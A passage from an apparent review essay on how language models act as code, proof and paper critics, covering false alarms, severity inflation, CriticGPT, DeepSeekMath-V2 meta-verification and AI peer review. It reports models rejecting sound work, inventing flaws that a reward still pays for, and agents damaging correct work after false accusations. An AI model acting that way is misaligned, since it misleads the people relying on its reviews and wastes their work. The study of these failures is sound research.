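The longest prompt asks for the verdict first, then for an explanation and a fix if the verdict is no. GPT-4o writes its reply in order, so reasoning in the explanation can't have caused its extra rejections. The format of the request may have caused them, since only a no leads to an explanation and a fix. Asking for an explanation alone raised GPT-4o's false alarms from 43 to 96 and eliminated its misses. Asking for a fix as well added another 24 false alarms, though there were no misses left to eliminate.

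In 61 replies across the three collections, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that its explanation then defended. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, approving programs and then describing defects in them, so its comments gave a worse impression of the code than its verdicts did.

Some of the original 43 false alarms may have been fair objections, because a short task description can have more than one reasonable reading and the correct program in the collection follows only one. This ambiguity does not explain the rise to 120, since the programs and descriptions stayed the same.

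### The reasons models gave

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model alleged a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1% it added a requirement the task never stated, in 13.2% it alleged an error at a boundary (such as < in place of ≤), and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about speed, style and rounding were less common.

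When the models rejected sound code, most of their explanations claimed that the program would give wrong answers, which is a serious fault. This suggests that minor objections to style and speed don't account for most of the rejections. But the prompt asked whether the code met a requirement, and an objection to a variable name can hardly justify answering no. The same models might produce far more trivial objections in an open-ended review. The experiment also didn't measure inflated severity, since nobody asked the models how much harm the alleged errors would do.

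A model gets credit for rejecting a buggy program whatever reason it gives, so GPT-4o compared the explanations for correct rejections with the recorded bugs. Depending on the model and the collection, the explanation matched the recorded type of bug in 38% to 75% of cases. These figures probably understate how often the models found the real bug. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12. The explanation identified that condition but counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the recorded type was a wrong value.

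### Judges that accept bad criticism

Other researchers have found that model judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Six models wrote comments on the programs to help the students fix them, and human experts labelled every comment valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the comments. Most recognised over 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones.

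If invalid comments are treated as the defects to detect, a judge with exactly those rates has a d′ of about 1.1 and a threshold of +1.2. It is worse at telling good from bad than GPT-4o was on HumanEval, and it objects much less readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid comments (53.5%), but it also rejected far more of the valid ones, accepting only 83.8%. Its d′ is also about 1.1, with a threshold of about +0.4, so it objected more readily than the typical judge but was no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

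Overall accuracy does not reveal this leniency, because only 453 of the 5,973 labelled comments were invalid. A judge that approved every comment would be right 92% of the time.

The leniency can be consistent with the results on HumanEval because Jin and Chen showed the models programs, while Jain and colleagues showed them criticism of programs. A judge that accepts an invalid criticism may be accepting a problem that does not exist. That would overstate the program's faults, as rejecting sound code does. A general tendency to agree would explain why judges accept bad comments, but it should also make them pass buggy programs, which GPT-4o and Claude rarely did. A tendency to assume that something is wrong would explain both results.

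Other differences between the tasks could account for part of the gap. Every student program was wrong, so a comment that claimed there was an error was likely to be right. An invalid comment can also diagnose the error correctly but propose a fix that fails, which makes it harder to catch than a bug that breaks a ten-line function. The experts also counted as valid 900 comments that only suggested optional improvements to the code or gave redundant information, so a judge could approve trivial comments without making an error.

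A developer who uses one model to screen another's findings should expect many false ones to get through. Adding more judges helps only a little. A majority vote of all fourteen judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the group caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

Newer models can be just as credulous about accusations against their own work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models as coding agents. After an agent finished a task correctly, it received a false claim that its work had caused a later failure. It could not check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Instead, agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. An agent has more reason than a judge to defer, since the accusation may come from the person it works for.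 Still, some of the stronger models damaged the work even after finding evidence that supported it.

### Newer models told to find bugs

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, and some recent models do much better on controls that contain no defects. In the memory experiment described earlier, Claude models without notes about the user rarely found fault with sound arguments. But those arguments were short, and the models were not told to look for faults.

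Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, gave ten recent models that instruction. They took copies of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The models searched these copies for bugs. No model found more than 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of a model's findings matched a bug on the list.

Most of the findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, even though the measured precision was only 8%. A panel of models tried to confirm a sample of 100 findings from each of nine models by writing a demonstration that triggered each bug. It confirmed about 85% of those on which it reached a verdict. The researchers also graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93% of the 131 that neither side found inconclusive. This panel is more credible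 than judges that only read a comment and approve it, because it needed a working demonstration to confirm a bug.

The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89% to 95% of those from the other six models. A user of the first three would have to discard roughly one finding in three.

Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort setting did not lower the share of its reported bugs that were on the maintainers' list. It reported 2,027 bugs at the lowest setting, 6.5% of them on the list, and 6,636 at the highest, 7.1% of them on the list. This differs from GPT-4o's result with the longest prompt, perhaps because a higher effort setting gives a model more time to examine the code, while the longest prompt only asked for more text after the verdict.

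The number of bugs a model reports can depend more on how the code is divided between sessions than on how much code there is. When each of 20 projects was searched in a single session, Luna reported 65 bugs in total and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86. When Paina and colleagues split the same projects into 740 small batches, with a separate session and more detailed instructions for each, Luna reported 2,774 bugs and Sonnet 5 reported 3,472. Both models averaged between three and five findings per session in both setups. They may tend to produce lists of a similar length regardless of the amount of code, which would mean too few findings on a large project and could mean too many on a small, sound file. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because some sessions may have reported nothing and others dozens. With the smaller batches, the share of findings that were on the maintainers' list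 fell from 32.3% to 7.0% for Luna and from 17.4% to 5.8% for Sonnet 5.

Every project in *PROBE* contained bugs, so it cannot show how often these models would flag a sound project. *PROBE* does suggest that the main problem with the better recent models is now true findings that nobody acts on. Local faults made up a larger share of the models' findings than of the maintainers' fixes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons accounted for 18.5% of the findings and 9.9% of the fixes. The models also reported more failures on degenerate values, like the bug the empty list causes in the noticeboard script. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a type of input it was supposed to support.

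Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Many of those bugs may be minor, but a serious bug can also go unfixed because nobody has noticed it.

Capable models also make defect-free controls harder to build. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), models examined files in which developers had already repaired a known security hole. On average, 25% of the leading models' alerts concerned other real bugs, which developers fixed later. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 57.5%, so treating those files as sound would have more than doubled its count of false alarms.

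### Do models notice serious problems first?

A critic that focuses too much on trivia might catch small defects and miss large ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this with its benchmark, MCR-Bench, which contains 2,269 tasks drawn from code changes that went through several rounds of human review. Each defect the reviewers raised has a severity label, from "trivial" for cosmetic problems such as misspellings to "critical" for crashes and lost data. The table shows how often, on average, seven models found defects at each level.

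| Severity | Share of all defects | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 41% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45% |
| Major | 20.2% | 52% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52% |

The models were somewhat better at finding major and critical defects than trivial ones. Blockers, which stop other work until someone fixes them, do not fit the pattern, but they are rare. Zheng and colleagues think serious defects leave clearer traces in the code and the discussion. Nearly half the defects the human reviewers raised were trivial or minor, so a model trained on reviews like theirs would have learned to raise small problems, such as misspellings.

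Four programmers also looked for the causes of the models' errors. They attributed 27.8% of false alarms to "over-reviewing", in which a model presents a suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect. Of the causes they identified, this is the closest to an attempt to appear thorough, though the programmers could see only the comments, not why the models made them. A larger share (32.5%) came from losing track of the review and reporting defects that the developer had already fixed. Another 22.4% came from a lack of knowledge about the project or its field. The programmers attributed 6.5% of misses to sycophancy, in which the model accepted a developer's claim without checking the code.

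Hit rates measure which defects a model notices, so they can't show whether it overstates how serious those defects are. That requires comparing the model's severity labels with independent ones, and even studies that collect severity labels often don't make this comparison. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) asked five models to review 150 code changes and mark every finding critical, high, medium or low. They used severity to weight the scores, with a critical finding counting eight times as much as a low one, but did not report whether the models' labels were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 found more of the bugs than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29% against 25%), while more of Sonnet's findings were correct (56% against 49%). Haiku had the better overall score until the weights were applied, which put Sonnet ahead. Sonnet may have concentrated on serious bugs, but this result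 does not show that either model rated their severity accurately.

### Ratings on a defined scale

Security researchers rate the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has published rules. An assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics, such as how much confidential data it exposes and whether an attacker needs an account. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10, which determines whether the flaw is low, medium, high or critical. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) used CVSS in *Narratives Mislead*, the most direct test of severity inflation so far. They collected 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders to find security flaws, and compared the scores that eight older models gave with those that vendors and researchers had agreed on.

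The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.6% of reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. The 30 combinations scored between 45% and 91% of reports too high, and between 7% and 48% too low. A judge whose errors were random would overrate about half the reports, so only the upper end of the first range is evidence of inflation. Even with a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

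Part of this could be a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Random errors will mostly raise the ratings of low-severity reports, which have little room to be underrated, and lower those of critical reports. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, called only two reports critical when 43 were. But seven of the eight models rated too many reports high, which avoidance of the extremes would not explain by itself.

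Feng and colleagues studied the explanations for four reports in detail and found three ways in which the models arrived at inflated ratings:

- **They treated possible harm as demonstrated harm.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that someone could use it to plant a program giving further access. The agreed rating for loss of confidential data was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss "high".
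- **They confused the amount of damage with its scope.** In CVSS, scope changes only if an attack crosses from one security authority into another. The official guide gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all the system files Word can already reach, where the scope is unchanged. All eight models answered that it had changed.
- **They assumed the worst when information was missing.** GPT-4o, for example, noted that a report was incomplete and chose a higher rating to be safe.

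Models can make all of these errors without trying to impress anyone. A model can justify a high severity rating with one plausible route to serious harm. To justify a low rating, it has to rule out such routes, and a report rarely contains enough information for that. The reports are also biased toward high severity, because the people who write them usually earn more for severe flaws. A model that repeats their exaggeration makes much the same mistake as the judges that accepted invalid comments on student programs.

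A stronger model can make the first of these errors too. Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a report about a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The report didn't mention a takeover, but Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and it scored the flaw 6.1. After another model reorganised the report to separate the evidence from the reporter's claims, Opus scored the flaw 4.2. The 6.1 was too high compared with the 3.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, but too low compared with the agreed score of 8.1 on Huntr. These two sources disagreed on three of the four reports in this part of the study.

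A model's severity label is sometimes wrong because it doesn't match the model's own assessment. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), the severity label written by a model without special training matched its own numerical score in only 37.0% of cases. When the researchers instead calculated the level from the model's ratings on the individual metrics, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. The wrong labels were therefore partly due to a failure to apply the scale, rather than to poor judgement alone.

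Models can also underrate problems. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) tested two small models on 2,000 bug reports from the Eclipse software project. The reports were divided almost equally between critical, major, minor and trivial, and the prompt briefly defined each level. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B labelled 1,276 of the reports minor and Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 1,353 minor. They recognised only 16% and 13% of the critical reports, respectively. The size of this bias is uncertain because the software that read the answers recorded "minor" whenever it found no valid label, and the researchers had not kept the original replies.

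Those two models did resemble the models in the CVSS study in hardly ever using the bottom of the scale. Llama rated 31 reports as trivial and Qwen rated 90 as trivial, although 509 were trivial. Training on 16,000 labelled reports changed this and gave the two models opposite biases. Llama then chose "major" far too often, while Qwen put too many reports at the two ends of the scale. Two models trained on the same examples can therefore make severity errors in different directions, depending on the details of their training.

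The human labels in this study are also unreliable. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research on Eclipse and two other projects, which found that about half of duplicate reports had different severity ratings even though they described the same bug. A model that disagrees with the recorded rating half the time may be as consistent as the people who chose it.

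## What happens when critics are trained

Tests on finished models can show how often a critic errs, but not why. Developers who train a critic can change the reward and see whether the critic's findings change. If it invents more problems under one reward than under another, the reward is part of the cause, whether or not the model has a goal of appearing thorough. But developers often change the training examples at the same time, and these can affect the findings just as much.

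### Planted bugs and human ratings

OpenAI described in useful detail how it trained CriticGPT in 2024, though today's models are much better at finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractors' own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on every question in the form described earlier and also gave it an overall grade. A reward model learned to predict the overall grades, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

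This is training on human approval, which Guttenbeil suspects produces exaggerated criticism. But contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

In the tests, contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. Some of the code contained planted bugs, and some contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had caught. On ChatGPT's mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 62.8% of the time. On planted bugs, which people found harder to spot, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The human critics typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library the code used.

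The human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than the models' critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, but McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT's rate was still quite high.

Training on human ratings therefore seems to have made invented problems rarer. Before the researchers added the search described below, CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT and could be less thorough on ChatGPT's own mistakes. ChatGPT had also had more training overall. CriticGPT caught more problems and invented fewer than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. This counts against the idea that rewarding human approval always makes a critic exaggerate. However, the contractors had a description of a known bug, which an ordinary user doesn't have. They also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught the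 known bug, so training probably penalized nitpicks inconsistently.

All the code in these tests had a known bug, so there were no clean controls. The closest substitute was a set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of such answers to a similar degree. CriticGPT evidently found faults that people had overlooked. But in about three quarters of the cases, the reported problem was false or fairly minor, or the contractor failed to see why it mattered.

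CriticGPT's three published sample critiques all end by saying the issues need to be addressed or rectified, although McAleese and colleagues say at least one issue in the second sample is invented. The rating form had no question about tone or severity, so contractors could discourage such endings only through the overall grade.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Since longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more, McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. They had it write many critiques of the same code and chose among them. They called the method Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

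1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to quote part of the code and comment on it. Generate four versions.
2. Score the four versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove any closing paragraph that doesn't quote the code, add the marker again to force another comment, and generate four continuations of each version.
4. Repeat the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, which makes 28.
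5. Choose the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Each comment adds λ to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. The shorter critique has the higher total when λ is 0.1, by 1.2 to 0.9, but the longer one does when λ is 0.3, by 1.9 to 1.6. An extra comment raises the total whenever it lowers the reward-model score by less than λ, so raising λ has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for complaining.

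McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments. They used the setting that averaged four comments for most of their results, including the 62.8% preference, but said they did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

The search has a drawback when the code is correct. Every candidate critique begins by quoting the code, so the search never compares a list of problems with a critique that has no comments. CriticGPT could in principle quote a line and then approve it, but it was trained to point out problems. The format might therefore lead a critic built this way to fill its reviews with doubtful findings, even if the reward model gave them low scores.

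Changing λ either reduces missed problems and adds nitpicks and invented problems, or does the reverse. When contractors received a CriticGPT critique as a draft, they deleted comments more often than they added them. At the same level of thoroughness, the edited critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques did at any setting of λ. Checking a reported problem seems to be easier than producing a good list from scratch, and later researchers trained models to do the checking.

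### The right score for the wrong reason

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. They observed that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any defects, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with fatal errors. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the training used their scores as the correct answers.

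The first version of the reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the reply contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a reply in the required form is 1 minus the distance between the two scores.

This reward doesn't depend on what the analysis says. As Shao and colleagues point out, a verifier can give a flawed proof the correct score, invent the flaw, and still earn the full reward. They responded with meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported defects exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to reproduce their grades. The new reward was

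R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the verifier's analysis of a proof. It is 0 if all the reported defects are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all well founded, it is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the defects. An analysis that reports no defects can also get 1, even if the proof is obviously wrong. By itself, that rule would reward the verifier for reporting no defects, but R_score is 0 when the verifier gives full marks to a worthless proof.

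To see the effect, take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n, and this attempt to prove it:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even, so the product is divisible by 2. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the product is 0, 6, 24 and 60. These are all divisible by 3, so the product is always divisible by 3, and therefore by 6.

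The claim is true, but four examples don't prove that the product is always divisible by 3. The table shows what four possible analyses would earn if the experts scored this proof 0 and the meta-verifier applied its rules correctly.

| What the verifier reports | Its score | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four examples prove nothing in general | 0 | 1 | 1 |
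| The factorisation in the first line is wrong (it isn't) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of these defects | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No defects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward doesn't depend on whether the reported defects are real or invented. Meta-verification can also penalise inflated severity. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 because one step was unexplained, a verifier that described this omission correctly but scored the proof 0 would earn 0.5 under the first reward. It would earn 0.25 under the second because its score doesn't fit the defect.

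On a sound proof, an invented flaw that lowers the score also lowers the first reward, so the cases so far show only that this reward permits invention. It can also favour invention when the verifier cannot tell whether a proof is sound. Suppose the verifier finds no flaw in a proof, but 60% of similar proofs in training scored 0 and 40% scored 1. Scoring this proof 0 gets an average reward of 0.6, and scoring it 1 gets 0.4. Training therefore favours rejection, and the verifier has to write something to explain it. With meta-verification, a rejection based on an invented flaw gets no reward, while passing the proof still gets 0.4 on average. In terms of the earlier inequality about invented findings, meta-verification raises the chance that an invented flaw is detected.

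On proofs held back from training, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. Since the possible grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.85 means that between 15% and 30% of the analyses got less than full marks, and an average of 0.96 means that between 4% and 8% did. Not all of these had invented defects, because an analysis also loses marks for poor expression or a score that doesn't fit. A bigger problem is that the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly even though they are wrong.

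### Checking the checker

Another way to prevent this is to replace the meta-verifier with a fixed rule. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a verifier that decides whether an image matches a description. When the verifier rejects an image, it must draw a box around the fault. A program then compares this box with the correct one and calculates a score by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A box drawn around an invented fault elsewhere in the image scores 0, however convincing the accompanying text is.

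For images that don't match, the reward multiplies the mark for the verdict by the mark for the box, much as Shao and colleagues' reward did. Training with boxes worked about as well as training with written explanations graded by another model. One verifier's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations. Zhang and colleagues then separated the two tasks, because a verifier that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing about where the fault is. This raised accuracy to 68.0%, but it also let the verifier earn the full reward for a correct verdict without locating the fault. These accuracy figures don't measure whether invented faults became rarer. The method also works only for problems that have a location, and a missing assumption in a proof doesn't have one.

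*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, states that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. The paper gives no sample size or results table for this comparison and doesn't explain who decided which issues were invented. The claim is plausible, but these numbers shouldn't count as evidence of how well meta-verification works.

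### How verifiers become stricter

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* by Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provides a better-documented comparison, using university-level proofs. Experts marked each error as fatal if it invalidated the whole argument, or recoverable if a small correction would fix it. The researchers then trained a verifier in several ways and tested each version on 94 proofs not used in training. The last two columns of the table follow from the error rates.

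| Training | False alarms | Misses | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 48.4% | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 34.5% | 32.7% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 33.9% | 27.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| The same reward, with more expert-labelled proofs | 43.2% | 20.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| The same again, with more valid proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% | 1.63 | +0.08 |

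Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict led to fewer misses but hardly changed the number of false alarms. The test used only 94 proofs, so even the fall in misses could be partly chance. The explanations may have improved, but the test counted only verdicts.

The choice of training proofs had a much larger effect. The extra expert-labelled proofs were difficult, and most were flawed. Training on them lowered the verifier's threshold for rejecting a proof and left d′ almost unchanged, so it rejected more of both the sound and the flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues then used the experts' corrections to repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 repaired ones to the training data. False alarms fell by more than half, and misses rose by less than three percentage points. A verifier trained mostly on flawed work can learn to reject too much, even when its reward includes a check on its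 explanations. CriticGPT was trained mostly on code with planted bugs, but nobody has reported whether this made it reject sound code.

A model can become a stricter judge without any reward for judging. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained two specialist versions of its Nemotron model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One version learned from examples, including about 236,000 verifications of proofs and 52,000 meta-verifications. The other learned to write proofs through reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues had based 24% of a proof-writing model's reward on how accurately it assessed its own work, because it tended to call its proofs correct when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Moshkov and colleagues removed self-assessment from the reward and rewarded only the proofs.

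They then tested both specialists and the original model as verifiers on 300 difficult proofs. Each model judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgements gave full marks. The original model rejected 22.8% of the correct proofs, the specialist trained on examples rejected 69.1%, and the specialist trained to write proofs rejected 64.2%. The specialists also accepted fewer incorrect proofs (4.5% and 12.4%, respectively) than the original model did (31.6%). These rates imply a d′ of about 1.2 for both the original model and the specialist trained on examples, and 0.8 for the specialist trained to write proofs. The specialists therefore needed less evidence to reject a proof but were no better at telling good proofs from bad.

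The comparison has weaknesses because a jury of three other models decided which proofs were correct, and the researchers chose the 300 proofs partly by the specialists' own scores. Still, the specialist trained to write proofs became much stricter, even though its reward did not depend on its judgments. Learning to write rigorous proofs may also teach a model to expect more rigour from others. Kong and colleagues found some support for this among 11 models, where the better proof writers tended to reject more proofs, both invalid and valid.

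This strictness was useful to NVIDIA because the system stops searching for a better proof if it accepts a bad one. If it rejects a good proof, the proof stays in the pool, and the system can revise it or submit it at the end. NVIDIA therefore accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements by the two specialists. In the test, this rule rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs and accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones. It would be unsuitable for marking students' homework because it rejects most correct work. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

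### Critical errors and justification gaps

Prompts can do some of the same work without any training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had general-purpose models write, check and correct olympiad proofs. Their prompt tells the verifier to report every issue and to sort the issues into two types:

- **A critical error** breaks the chain of reasoning. One example in the prompt is the claim that A > B and C > D together imply A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would mean that 2 > 4.) The verifier has to skip every step that depends on the error, but still check the parts that don't.
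- **A justification gap** is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The verifier has to assume that the step is true and check whether the rest of the proof works.

This scheme defines each label by what the problem does to the proof, which gives the verifier a firmer basis for rating severity than words like "major" or "serious" do. It is less useful for judging the size of a gap, because the prompt uses the same label for major and minor gaps. Huang and Yang note that a major gap can ruin a proof, while a minor one may just be concise writing.

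The verifier's list of issues, called a bug report, can then go through a review that removes false ones. The model that wrote the proof also reads the report, and if it disagrees with an item, it can reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a proof only after it passes verification five times.

After using the verifier for some time, Huang and Yang described how it behaved, though they did not measure how often it was wrong. It seldom missed critical errors. The errors it reported as critical were sometimes less serious, but they almost always needed some revision. It also reported gaps that a mathematician would not consider gaps. Calling a lesser error critical is severity inflation, since the problem is real but the rating is too high. Reward is not needed to explain this inflation, because the verifier is prompted to accept a solution only if every step is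 rigorously justified.

It is also unclear how many unfounded issues the review step removed. The same model wrote and reviewed the bug report, and the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on student programs failed to catch most invalid comments.

### What this says about general-purpose models

The specialist models show that training can make an evaluator stricter, and the analysis of DeepSeek's first reward shows how a reward can permit or even favour invented flaws. This evidence doesn't establish whether anything similar shaped the general-purpose models that people ask for criticism. Kong and colleagues tested several of these models on 888 proofs, and their results differed widely.

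GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, for instance treating a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a substantive error. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs and accepted 26.7% of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.6% of valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of invalid ones. The two models are about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones (d′ is about 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for Claude), but they differ in their threshold for rejecting a proof. Claude's threshold is about +1.1, which is very lenient. GPT-5.5's is about +0.1, which is roughly neutral, even though nearly all its wrong rejections come from excessive strictness. Most of the other models tested also accepted invalid proofs more often than they rejected valid ones.

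The test also measured how often a model rejected an invalid proof for a good reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete explanation. Rewarding a model only for its verdicts could produce this pattern, but so could the difficulty of the proofs, since it is easier to sense that a proof is wrong than to say where.

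We can't tell from a finished model's behaviour which of these happened, and guessing is risky, since the Nemotron specialist became strict by learning to write proofs. A proper test would train two copies of a general-purpose model on the same work, reward one for its verdicts alone and the other for verdicts with well-founded reasons, and compare their findings and severity ratings on clean controls. The comparison by Kong and colleagues comes closest, and its two rewards produced false-alarm rates of 34.5% and 33.9%.

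## How experts and recipients judge AI peer reviews

Scientific papers rarely allow a verdict as clear as whether a proof is valid, because competent readers can disagree about whether a small sample or an untested assumption matters. To find out whether AI reviewers exaggerate, researchers therefore have to ask people who understand the work. One large 2026 study had scientists rate individual criticisms, and another surveyed authors and reviewers at a conference.

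### Scientists rate the criticisms one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the human reviews, and each paper's authors had posted their original manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews in December 2025, when they were among the leading models. They could open supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published reviews.

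The scientists rated criticisms of papers in their own subfields, in three steps:

1. They decided whether the main point was correct and clear. If they had even a slight doubt about any part of it, they had to choose "not correct".
2. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo or a matter of style, for example) or not significant, which meant the review would be better without it.
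3. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

For each paper, the scientist also chose the best and the worst human review. The table gives averages across papers. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms. The last column shows the share of all criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

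| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Overall, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human, and the other two were statistically indistinguishable from the best human. The best human reviewer is a demanding standard because the same scientist picked the best review and rated its criticisms.

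The AI reviews also had a smaller share of trivial criticisms. The scientists rated 6% to 7% of each model's criticisms as correct but not worth including, compared with 15% for the best human reviewers and 28% for the worst. When they judged whole reviews, however, they rated GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than the best human reviewer on only about half the papers, and the other two models on just under a third.

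### Five criticisms against a full review

The models were prompted to give at most five criticisms, starting with the most significant, and to leave out minor issues. The human reviewers did not have to follow this rule. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, and one human review had 72.

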